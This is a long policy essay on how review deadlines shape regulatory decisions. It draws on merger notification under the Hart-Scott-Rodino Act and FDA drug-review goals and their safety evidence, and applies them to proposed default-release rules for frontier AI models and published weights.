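Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, before the Act companies often completed mergers before the agencies could study them, and courts were reluctant to break up the merged firms. Congress therefore moved the review to before the merger but did not require companies to get approval.

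Officials can end the waiting period early for a harmless deal. If they need more time, they can send a demand for documents and data, called a Second Request, before the first 30 days run out. This pauses the waiting period until both companies have substantially complied, after which officials usually get another 30 days. If the agency takes no action by then, the companies may complete the merger.

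A reviewer with unfinished work on day 29 therefore has to decide whether the case is worth a Second Request. The length of the pause depends largely on how fast the companies produce the requested material, so they can't use up the review time by being slow. After the second period, officials who object have to go to court, so they can't prolong the review just by staying silent. The FTC won an injunction against Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, a rival maker of heart valve devices, but lost its challenge to GTCR's purchase of Surmodics, a maker of medical device coatings.

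Second Requests are rare. In fiscal year 2025 the two agencies issued 41, covering 2.1% of the deals where they could have issued one. The share was ten times as high among deals worth over $10 billion (4 of 19). So most companies get a predictable wait, and the agencies save long investigations for a few cases, usually large ones.

Early termination has been much less predictable. The agencies granted 73% to 80% of requests for it in fiscal years 2016 to 2020. In February 2021 the FTC suspended the practice. It expected the suspension to be brief, but the suspension lasted four years, according to Wise (2025), in *Pace Of Early Terminations Suggests Greater M&A Scrutiny*.

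| Fiscal year | Requests for early termination | Granted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,374 | 1,102 | 80% |
| 2020 | 1,133 | 861 | 76% |
| 2021 | 2,124 | 417 | 20% |
| 2022 | 1,345 | 5 | under 1% |
| 2023 | 780 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 858 | 3 | under 1% |
| 2025 | 911 | 265 | 29% |

The practice resumed in February 2025. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) attributes the low figure for that fiscal year partly to the months before the restart. Companies were also slow to resume their requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dealmakers Welcome Speedier Review of Some M&A Transactions* (2025).

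During those four years, a company with a harmless merger could not get a quick answer but could still complete the deal after 30 days. The agencies could stop giving quick answers without notice, but they could not lengthen the standard wait. If the whole period had been discretionary, the same policy change might have left companies waiting indefinitely.

### De Mooy's proposal for AI models

De Mooy's August 2026 proposal for frontier models resembles the merger rule in that release would be allowed by default after a maximum period. It would also limit officials to letting the release proceed, attaching conditions, allowing a limited deployment, delaying release for a bounded time while they gather evidence, or restricting it under a named legal authority. They would have to give written reasons tied to published standards, and the developer could appeal to another government authority.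 Under this proposal, Commerce would at least have had to name its legal authority and explain the danger to hold back Fable 5 "until further notice."

The option to delay for more evidence is the most likely loophole. De Mooy wants the delay bounded but sets no number of days and does not rule out a second delay. If officials could declare the evidence incomplete every 30 days, they would have the same freedom Kelsey had. The merger rule closes this loophole by allowing one demand for information and one further period, after which the dispute goes to court. An AI statute could do the same, but it would need to define when a developer has substantially complied and specify what happens if the developer retrains the model during the review. Restarting the review would make sense after a major change, while a minor repair might justify only a few extra days for the affected tests.

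### When a release can't be undone

Release by default is easiest to defend when officials can correct a mistake afterwards. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user in June because the model ran on computers it controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. Once other people have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor a government can get every copy back.

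Published model weights are harder to recall than thalidomide was. In 1962 the FDA obtained a list of the doctors who had received the drug and set out to visit each one to collect what was left. A drug company can also stop making more, whereas anyone with a single surviving copy of a model's weights can make any number of others, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. If a rule allows publication on day 31 and examiners find on day 35 that the model can help an attacker shut down a power grid, they can do little but warn people and strengthen defences.

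The difference is one of degree. An attacker can also do lasting damage with a hosted model before the developer switches it off, but switching it off stops further use.

De Mooy's proposal does not deal with this problem directly. It says a review should examine how a model will be released, including whether its weights will be open, but it applies the same expiry rule to every model. A better rule would let the developer offer the model through its own servers when time runs out, but require an actual decision before it publishes the weights. A developer that had passed review for hosted use would then need a second review before publishing the weights.

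Requiring a decision before release is also risky, because officials who dislike open models could block one by never deciding. A partial answer, suggested by the 1962 amendments, is to give the developer a prompt hearing before someone other than the examiners if they miss the deadline. Congress would have to pass a statute to create this right. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so officials who run out of time can ask a developer to keep its weights private but can't use the order to force it to.

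## How deadlines change approval decisions

A PDUFA goal can affect which drugs the FDA approves, even though a drug isn't released automatically when the agency misses the goal. Missing a goal has drawbacks, which a reviewer with lingering doubts can avoid by approving the drug in time.

### A reviewer's choice near the deadline

Suppose a reviewer can approve a drug today or study it for longer. Let p be the probability that the drug proves harmful, and H the damage to the agency if it does, through bad headlines, congressional hearings and lost trust. Let W be the expected burden on the agency of continuing the review, which takes staff time and draws complaints from the company and from patients who want the drug. The reviewer approves when p × H is less than W, so the highest probability of harm the reviewer will accept is W/H.

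A penalty D for deciding late raises the loss from continuing the review from W to W + D, and so raises the highest acceptable risk from W/H to (W + D)/H. If H is 100 and W and D are both 5, that limit doubles from 5% to 10%. The deadline would then lead a reviewer to approve a drug with an 8% chance of proving harmful instead of studying it further, despite having learned nothing new about it.

The penalty affects the decision only as the deadline approaches. Four months before the deadline, another week of study won't make the decision late. The day after the deadline, the agency has already incurred the penalty, and approving the drug won't undo it, so the limit drops back to 5% and the 8% drug has to wait. If reviewers behave this way, approvals should cluster just before the deadline and drop just after it, and the cluster should include drugs that a reviewer under less pressure would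 have held back.

This arithmetic leaves out a third choice, which is to refuse the drug by sending a complete response letter. That also meets the FDA's goal, so a deadline could produce hurried refusals instead of hurried approvals. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation. Patients may wait months longer for a good drug. Carpenter and colleagues can't measure how often this happens because their data cover only drugs that the FDA eventually approved.

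### Carpenter and Grimmer's model

In practice, a reviewer's estimate of the risk changes as evidence comes in. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, built this into a model of an official who watches a product's record accumulate and must choose when to approve. The record at time t is

X(t) = μt + σw(t) + λξt − (Z₁ + Z₂ + …)

Here μ is the product's true quality, which the official doesn't know, and σw(t) is random noise. Each Z is the damage from one adverse event, such as severe liver poisoning. The term λξt is the damage the official expected by time t, so adverse events count against the product only when they are more frequent or more serious than expected.

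The official's uncertainty about quality after t months is V(t) = 1/(1/s + t/σ²), where s is the initial uncertainty. If s is 1 and σ² is 4, the first two months reduce the uncertainty from 1 to 0.67, while months eleven and twelve reduce it only from 0.29 to 0.25. The official therefore learns less from each additional month, and the evidence needed for approval falls as the review goes on.

A deadline adds a bonus for approving in time, which works like a penalty for being late. The bonus lowers the bar for approval until the deadline, when the bar jumps back up. In the model, good news builds up gradually while bad news can arrive suddenly, so no product can clear the higher bar straight away, and approvals stop completely for a while after the deadline.

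The simpler arithmetic predicts this pattern. In the model, if Congress moves a deadline back and keeps the bonus the same, wrongful approvals stay level or increase, because reviewers apply the lower standard for longer. Giving reviewers ten months instead of six would not by itself remove the pressure to approve doubtful drugs. The model may exaggerate this, since it leaves out the possibility that a longer review makes the product safer, for instance through a better label. Carpenter and Grimmer acknowledge that a product's eventual quality or danger may depend on how long the official spends reviewing it.

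The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. In the simulations, when the bonus was available for 26 units of time, raising it from 0.5 to 10 cut the expected approval time from 75.8 units to 11.4. The rate of wrongful approvals barely changed at low bonuses, climbed steeply as the bonus rose from 11 to 13, and then levelled off. A legislature that increased the pressure gradually could see little change in wrongful approvals for several steps and then a sharp rise at the next.

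Deadlines can make approval times less predictable by splitting products into a group approved just before the deadline and another approved well after it. Carpenter and Grimmer looked for this pattern in the FDA's priority drugs. Between 1988 and 2002, the average approval time fell by more than five months and the drug-review staff nearly doubled, but the spread of approval times did not shrink. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the deadlines and the extra staff were introduced together. If they are right, a fixed review period gives companies less certainty about a launch date than it appears to.

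Deadlines also help patients who need a good drug get it sooner, and Carpenter and Grimmer say that this benefit could outweigh the harm from the extra errors.

### The 2008 study and the FDA's objections

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already looked for such an effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, March 2008). They studied 313 new drugs and found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before a deadline. Of the 97 drugs approved in those two months, 14 (14%) later left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, compared with 7 of the other 216 (3%).

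The study suggests that a decision in month six is riskier when the deadline is also in month six. It is poor evidence that a six-month review is more dangerous than a twelve-month one, because the length of the review showed no relation to later problems.

The FDA immediately disputed the data and, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, could not replicate the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the agency's drug centre, criticised the study but said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. He in effect conceded half of the study, the bunching of approvals near the deadline.

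The remark also shows how differently the two sides sorted the drugs, because the study put fewer than a third in the near-deadline group. Resubmissions may be part of the reason. A company that answers a complete response letter gets a new review deadline, and the FDA may approve the drug just before it. If researchers count only from the first submission, they put the drug in the comparison group, even though its reviewers also faced a deadline.

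In July, Carpenter published corrected figures showing that 15% of 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but accused the FDA of missing "a whole bunch" in its own records. Carpenter also released the raw data and a 151-page memo.

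The correction cut the near-deadline drugs' risk from about four and a half times that of the other drugs to three times. The new percentages correspond to about 13 affected drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. If timing made no difference, about 7 of those 24 would have been near-deadline drugs. Chance alone would rarely produce 13, but a few disputed dates could account for much of the difference. Moving three of the 13 into the other group would narrow the gap to about 12% against 6%.

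Carpenter told reporters that nobody could show that two more months would have made the difference for any single drug, according to KFF Health News. Carpenter also thought that Congress should rely less on deadlines and pay for many more full-time staff. That spring the FDA was already following the review goals less strictly.

### The cluster moves with the deadline

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues has the best evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides. They estimated how likely the agency was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review, after adjusting for staff numbers and which large company had applied.

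For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, they report that the approval rate was eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. For standard drugs, the peak in approvals moved when the deadline moved. The table gives their approval rate as a multiple of a baseline from before the deadlines.

| Month of review | Under the 12-month deadline | Under the 10-month deadline |
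|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Larger budgets or better computers could have made reviews faster in the 1990s, but they are unlikely to have caused the peak in approval decisions to shift when the deadline changed.

The approval rate falls less clearly after the deadline than Carpenter and Grimmer's model predicts. Under the 10-month deadline, the rate halved in month 11, but the difference was not statistically significant, and approvals rose again in month 13. Extensions may explain this second rise, since the FDA can extend the deadline by three months when a company submits a major amendment late in the review. Approvals of priority drugs also rose a second time in month nine, three months after their deadline.

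### Later safety problems in the 2012 study

Carpenter and colleagues then asked whether the drugs in the cluster did worse on the market. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, they compared those approved in the deadline month or the month before with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same condition, the company's past approvals and the year of submission.

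The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities.) The near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued dosage forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

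These estimates are very imprecise. The published standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the true increase in risk could be slight or very large. The study is also not an independent check on the 2008 result, because many of the same drugs must be in both.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by matching near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. The results varied somewhat with the method, but no version produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. But matching can correct only for differences the researchers measured, and a reviewer may know that an application is messy in ways no database records.

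They suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult an advisory committee of outside experts. The label tells doctors what dose to use, which patients should not take the drug and what dangers to watch for. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the report described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process".

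Committee meetings are a chance to catch a bad label. Carpenter and colleagues looked at 26 meetings on new drugs in 2008. All of them discussed the label, only two cursorily. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those under deadlines were less likely to have gone before a committee than those without deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had fewer committee reviews than those approved at other times. This second comparison is more relevant, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

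A hurried label could easily lead to a boxed warning later, because the warning corrects the label. Hurried labelling explains withdrawals less well, since a better label might not have kept the drug on sale. If labelling is the main problem, the FDA could address it by starting work on the label earlier, without lengthening the review.

### The reanalyses by FDA staff

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reworked the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety* and rejected its conclusion. They argued that it left out obvious confounders (other factors that could affect both when the FDA approves a drug and how safe it turns out to be) and that its data contained several clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding plausible confounders, they found that the link between time constraints and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

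All three also worked on a separate test with other FDA officials. Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database to follow 219 drugs that companies submitted after November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither clinical trial size nor approval timing predicted these events. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, explained that the timing measure was how close to the goal date the FDA approved the drug.

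Priority review did predict new boxed warnings, so it could create a false link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Priority drugs treat more serious conditions, so doctors and regulators accept more risk from them, and these drugs might also be more likely to win approval near a deadline. But the 2012 study had allowed for priority status, and its results for boxed warnings, withdrawals and safety alerts were similar for priority and standard drugs. Other confounders or errors in the data would have to account for most of the disagreement.

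The FDA's staff knew the agency's records better than outsiders did, but the agency had agreed to the deadlines and would have been embarrassed to find that they hurt patients. Carpenter had been defending the original finding in public since 2008. The data can't easily settle the dispute because, with only 11 withdrawals and 30 boxed warnings among 219 drugs, a study could miss a moderate increase in risk. The earlier studies also included drugs submitted between 1993 and late 1997, under the first deadlines, while the 2017 sample excluded them.

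A separate team led by Nicholas Downing did find more safety events after drugs were approved near the deadline (reported in Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

It is well established that decisions bunch before deadlines, but whether the bunching harms patients is still disputed. Downing's result makes it harder to dismiss the harm as a product of Carpenter's data errors, but neither 3.27 nor 6.92 is a settled estimate of the harm a deadline causes.

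Carpenter and Grimmer suggested a sharper test: comparing drugs approved immediately before a deadline with those approved immediately after. If chance determined which side of the deadline a drug fell on, the comparison would be close to an experiment. But their own model has no approvals immediately after the deadline. Some do occur in practice, but reviewers probably have a reason for letting a drug run late, so the two groups would differ from the start.

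### Rushing without a deadline

Abolishing an agency's formal deadlines might not stop approvals from clustering, because they also cluster at the ends of months and years. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea and found that 18.64% came in December, compared with the roughly 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also surged at the ends of months. In the United States, regulators approved 45.5% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

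Formal review goals can't easily explain this. The goals differ from country to country, and each runs from the date of the application, so due dates fall throughout the year. Cohen and colleagues know of no official target at any of these regulators for approvals by the end of December. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, but its fiscal year ends in September.

Drug approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a natural break.

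Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European estimate is statistically stronger than the American one, which barely meets a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Month-end approvals showed a similar pattern. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, American reports per December-approved drug rose by about another 10%, which fits the idea that heavier workloads lead to hastier reviews.

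Adverse-event reports are a rough measure of safety, because a safe drug with ten million users can generate more of them than a dangerous drug with ten thousand. Cohen and colleagues allowed for market size in the American data and still found the effect. They also found no sign that December drugs were more novel, or that companies timed their riskiest applications to come due in December.

Officials clearing their desks could in principle issue a rush of refusals, but Cohen and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the dates of refusals. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they suggest that officials lean towards approval because the public and the press count approvals, and because industry and patient groups usually lobby for drugs to be approved.

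Their estimate of deaths is much less certain than the surge itself. American and European regulators together approved about 77 drugs each December, and the average drug drew about 1,200 reports. A 20% increase comes to about 18,500 extra reports, and 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions the figure rises to 9,000. The calculation assumes that hurried review caused all the extra reports and that the drugs caused every reported death. It also leaves out patients the drugs helped. Cohen and colleagues say the overall effect on welfare is unclear, because faster approval could be an improvement if regulators are normally too cautious.

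These results weaken the case for using discretionary review to prevent rushing. Officials without a deadline may still hurry before Christmas, and outsiders would have more trouble noticing because they would have no published goal date to compare with the decision date.

### Ways to reduce the rush

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a monthly cap, such as a rule that regulators may not approve more than twice as many drugs in a month as they averaged over the previous 11 months. This cap would do little in the United States, where December accounted for about 15% of approvals and the other months averaged 7.7%, so a typical December would fall just under the limit. It would matter more in the other countries they studied, where December's share was about 21%.

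A tighter cap would create its own problem. Suppose the FDA reaches its limit on 15 December with five drugs ready for approval and due for a decision under PDUFA before the new year. It would have to break the cap, miss the PDUFA goals or send those companies complete response letters that the evidence did not justify.

The second remedy is a "holding tank". Drugs approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, would not go on sale immediately. Officials would review them again after the rush, perhaps in early January. This is more promising than a cap because it adds scrutiny when a hurried reviewer is most likely to have missed something, and it delays each patient's access by only a few weeks. It would work best if a different reviewer took the second look, since people are often reluctant to reverse a decision they have just made.

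Changing the penalty might also help. In the arithmetic above, cutting D from 5 to 1 would lower the highest acceptable risk from 10% to 6%. A penalty that grew a little with each late day would also remove most of the incentive to finish on one particular date, because a decision made the day after the deadline would be penalized only slightly more than one made on the deadline. Carpenter and Grimmer compare such penalties to a school taking marks off an essay for each day it is late, but they did not model them. Under the FDA's present goals, by contrast, a decision one day late counts as a missed goal.

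If the FDA used a holding tank, it would have to decide whether a drug meets its deadline when it enters the tank or when it leaves. If only the final release counted, reviewers with a goal date of 31 December would have a strong reason to approve the drug in the middle of the month, before the holding period began.

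## Whether faster drug review cost safety

Studies of approvals near deadlines don't settle whether drugs became more dangerous once the FDA took about a year to approve them instead of two or three. Reviewers can rush the end of a long review, and a short review with enough staff may not be rushed. Researchers who have studied review speed directly disagree, but their findings differ less than their conclusions do.

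### How much faster reviews became, and why

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) used FDA records on 662 new drugs to measure the time from application to final approval.

| Period | Mean months | Median months |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| First five years of PDUFA | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Next five years | 16.1 | 12.3 |

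After adjusting for the type of drug, they found that approval times fell by just under 2% a year before PDUFA, by 9–10% a year in its first five years and by about 5% a year in the next five. An earlier article by the same economists, with Berndt as lead author, attributed about two-thirds of the fall in approval times between 1992 and 2002 to PDUFA.

This analysis can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the added staff, because it doesn't include staff numbers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) did include them, and found that across 843 applications from 1977 to 2000, reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people added to the FDA's staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or Congress. Mark Fendrick, a senior author of the study, recommended hiring more people if the goal was to assess new drugs faster.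 Federal funding had already been increasing staff numbers quickly for about five years before PDUFA, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003).

The two results are compatible if PDUFA worked mainly by paying for reviewers, though nobody can divide the credit exactly.

The effect of faster review on safety depends partly on why the review is faster. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, describe two opposing effects. A shorter review by the same staff leaves more dangers undiscovered, but a larger staff should find more of them in a review of any given length. Twenty reviewers can put as many working hours into ten months as ten reviewers put into twenty months, so a faster review could be just as thorough.

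### Reports of adverse reactions

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, examined the serious adverse reactions that doctors and patients reported to the FDA during the first two years on sale of 310 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. Olson adjusted for how widely people used each drug, how novel it was, who took it and when it went on sale abroad. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reports of deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped fund the study. Once Olson accounted for review speed, it made little difference whether a drug came under the user-fee programme.

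Grabowski and Wang used a similar method on 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002 and concluded that review time had no association with adverse events. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out Olson's. In the version that treats every month of review alike, a review 10 months shorter is associated with about 6% more serious reports, with a 95% range from roughly 2% fewer to 15% more, which includes Olson's 12%. For deaths, the same version shows about 10% more reports, which is almost Olson's figure and is statistically significant. Grabowski and Wang discounted this result because a few unusual drugs may have produced it and the effect was not significant in their preferred version, where each extra month counts for less than the one before.

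Together, the two studies are consistent with a modest increase in reported harm, or perhaps no increase. They don't support the idea that halving review times made drugs twice as dangerous.

Grabowski and Wang found a clearer effect from where a drug was launched first. A drug that reached the United States a year after its first launch elsewhere drew about 20 fewer reports of serious side effects a year than one launched in the United States first. The sample average was 60 a year. Until the mid-1990s most new drugs went on sale abroad first, so American reviewers could learn from foreign patients' experience. Hiring more reviewers can't replace that experience, because rare side effects emerge only after many people have taken a drug.

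### Before and after 1992

*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after PDUFA. With up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7% of the later drugs had received a new boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of the earlier ones. The sample covered 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, of which 114 received boxed warnings and 32 left the market for safety reasons, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers, quoted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, suspected that shorter reviews and the FDA's greater power to leave studies until after approval had contributed to the higher rate, but they could not establish the cause.

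In an earlier article, Berndt and colleagues examined only withdrawals and found no significant change. About 2–3% of drugs left the market in both periods and at about the same pace. Philipson and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawals are so rare that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

These comparisons are hard to interpret, partly because dangers take so long to surface. Half of the boxed warnings in Frank and colleagues' sample came more than 12 years after the drug went on sale. A simple count of warnings in 2005 would have made drugs approved in 2000 look much safer than drugs approved in 1985. Researchers can compare drugs after equal time on the market, as Berndt and co-authors did, but then they have few years of data on the newer drugs.

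Monitoring of drug side effects also changes over time. In Canada, reports of adverse reactions rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions roughly doubled. If doctors report more side effects, regulators may issue more warnings even when new drugs are no more dangerous than old ones.

The drugs themselves also differed. In Grabowski and Wang's sample, the FDA put a boxed warning at launch on 5% of standard drugs, 24% of priority drugs, and 44% of drugs approved on an indirect measure of benefit. These figures exclude warnings that concern only pregnancy. Many of the drugs with boxed warnings treated cancer or AIDS. An agency that approves more such drugs will see more harm after approval even if its reviewers are as careful as before. But larger clinical trials should have made the later drugs look safer.

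Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, found that 22 of 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 had been withdrawn by October 2013, nearly all for safety reasons. The share withdrawn stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% in every five-year period, although Canada began charging drug companies fees in 1994. But Canadian approval times fell significantly only after 2006, so the steady rate is weak evidence about whether faster review affects safety. Each period also had only five to seven withdrawals, and the newest drugs had been on sale for as little as three years.

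Lexchin suggests that if surveillance improved while withdrawals stayed level, reviews before approval may have become less strict. I would infer the opposite, because better surveillance should catch more of the unsafe drugs on sale, and a level withdrawal rate would then suggest that regulators were approving fewer of them.

### What earlier access was worth

Philipson and colleagues also estimated the value of the time PDUFA saved. For each drug, they estimated when the FDA would have approved it without the Act, then calculated how much less its sales would have been worth with that delay. From sales, they estimated the combined benefit to companies and patients at $18 billion to $31 billion. At $100,000 per life-year, that is equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years.

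To estimate the harm, they counted deaths reported for the nine drugs that companies had submitted under PDUFA and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine without PDUFA and that the drugs had done no good. The 3,252 reported deaths came to about 56,000 lost life-years, which they call an extreme upper bound.

The figure of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years was calculated by converting a sum of money into years, not by measuring how much longer patients lived. Philipson and colleagues also tried a value of $300,000 per life-year, at which the same benefit equals only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years. The low end of that range is only slightly above 56,000. Sales are also a poor measure of health, because when a new drug replaces an equally good older one, its sales count as a benefit although patients have gained almost nothing.

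The figure of 56,000 is not a true upper bound either. It leaves out about 16,000 reported hospitalisations that did not end in death, harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, and unreported deaths. It includes 1,349 deaths for the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004. *FDA Drug Review Reforms* (Chorniy, Blair and Bailey, 2020) attributes more than 100,000 heart attacks and strokes in the United States to Vioxx. Still, it is harsh to blame PDUFA for all the harm from the nine drugs, since the FDA might well have approved some of them after a slower review. I think earlier access probably did more good than harm overall, but the margin is much less certain than the headline figures imply.

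### Peltzman's case against strict review

The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman compared the market shares of drugs launched before and after the amendments and concluded that patients had lost more from the shrinking supply of new drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones.

Chorniy and colleagues still hold that view, and add that delay discourages research. They find that a three-month delay is associated with one fewer drug in development for the same disease. Grabowski and Wang cite estimates that a year's delay raises the cost of developing a drug by 9–10%, including the cost of capital. On this view, slow review harms some patients because no company develops the drug that would have helped them.

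One reply to Peltzman is that the supply of new drugs could have shrunk for other reasons, such as a shortage of promising compounds or greater caution among companies after thalidomide. Another is that market share can't show whether a drug works, because before 1962 doctors often had no good trials to rely on. The link between delay and research could also have another explanation, because diseases that are harder to study could both slow the FDA's reviews and discourage companies from researching them.

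Peltzman's argument is also more about the evidence the FDA requires than about how long the agency takes to review it. Philipson and colleagues estimate that companies spend two to four times as long on human trials as the FDA spends on review. Reviewing the results faster recovers only part of the delay caused by requiring them, so someone could accept Peltzman's entire argument and still expect little benefit from cutting a ten-month review to eight months.

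### How much good the drug does

Suppose a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year that existing treatments would not, and causes 100. Approving it 10 months sooner prevents about 833 deaths and causes about 83, for a net gain of 750 lives. Now suppose the faster review also increases the deaths the drug causes by 11%, Olson's figure, for ten years, perhaps because the label is worse. That adds 110 deaths, far fewer than the 750 lives gained, so the faster review is clearly better.

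If the same drug prevents only 200 deaths a year, approving it 10 months sooner saves about 83 lives but loses 110. The faster and slower reviews lead to the same number of deaths if the drug prevents about 230 a year. If the drug is no better than what patients already take, the extra risk from faster review has no offsetting benefit.

In 1998, the FDA approved the breast cancer drug Herceptin in slightly less than five months because it was an important advance for women with one type of tumour. The drug carried a boxed warning about heart failure. By contrast, very few of the 32 withdrawn drugs in Frank and colleagues' sample had clearly unique benefits when the FDA approved them.

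Officials therefore can't use an average for all drugs to decide how long any one review should last. They would need to know how much better the product is than its alternatives, which is partly what the review is meant to find out.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In 2025 the FDA lost an unprecedented number of staff through layoffs, buyouts and early retirements. Its drug centre lost 746 people and gained six in the last quarter of the fiscal year, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, in which the consultancy The FDA Group summarised reporting by Endpoints News. FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025) recounted that reviewers were already covering for departed senior leaders that spring, on top of their own work and without their former support staff.

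Reviews of novel drugs hardly slowed. Of the 53 novel drugs and biological products approved in 2025, only two took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, and in both cases the agency had extended the review to study new data. Silverman and Pham (2026) also found in *It's About Time* that the FDA met nearly all its PDUFA goals for novel products. But a list of approvals leaves out drugs still under review at year's end. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets tracked decision dates and found that the FDA missed 11% of them in the third quarter, up from an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. Refusals also rose, to 15%.

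If the estimate from Carpenter, Chernew and Smith also applied to staff losses, losing 740 people would add two years to each review. Reviews had not slowed by anything like that much by the end of 2025. Many of those who left were probably not reviewers, and much of the work on that year's approvals was done before they left. The remaining staff may also have met their deadlines by examining each application less closely. The figures on punctuality can't rule this out, and if it happened, the resulting boxed warnings may not appear until the late 2030s. The staff shortage has continued, with more than 1,000 jobs still open at the agency in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

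A legislature that wants short reviews should therefore fund enough examiners for the workload and reserve some of them to monitor products after release. A report from the National Academies found that the staff PDUFA paid for had been used largely to shorten reviews, while limited resources threatened the FDA's ability to detect the risks of new drugs promptly. An agency should also publish how many examiner-hours each review received and whether it finished on time. If the hours fall while reviews still meet their deadlines, Congress could see years before any patients are harmed that reviews are becoming less thorough.

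## Fast tracks granted case by case

Examiners have limited time, and some products need more of it than others. This is the argument for letting officials sort products instead of giving each the same review.

Suppose ten models await review and two of them have a serious flaw. Suppose also that a review catches such a flaw with probability 40% if it lasts 10 days, 70% if it lasts 30 days and 90% if it lasts 60 days. If every model gets 30 days, the examiners spend 300 review-days and miss 0.6 flaws on average. If they spend 60 days on two models and 10 days on each of the other eight, they use 200 review-days. They then miss 0.2 flaws on average if the two flawed models get the long reviews, and 1.0 if officials choose at random which two models get them.

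Let q be the probability that a flawed model gets a long review. The examiners miss its flaw with probability 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q), so sorting misses fewer flaws than the flat rule, which misses 30%, only if q is above 60%. Picking the two models for long review at random would make q 20%.

Officials could make the task easier by using the 100 review-days they saved to give two more models long reviews. Four long reviews and six short ones take 300 days, and a flawed model would then get a long review if it ranked among the four most suspicious models instead of the top two. Sorting also gives most developers an answer in 10 days instead of 30, so a government that cared a lot about delay might accept a few more missed flaws.

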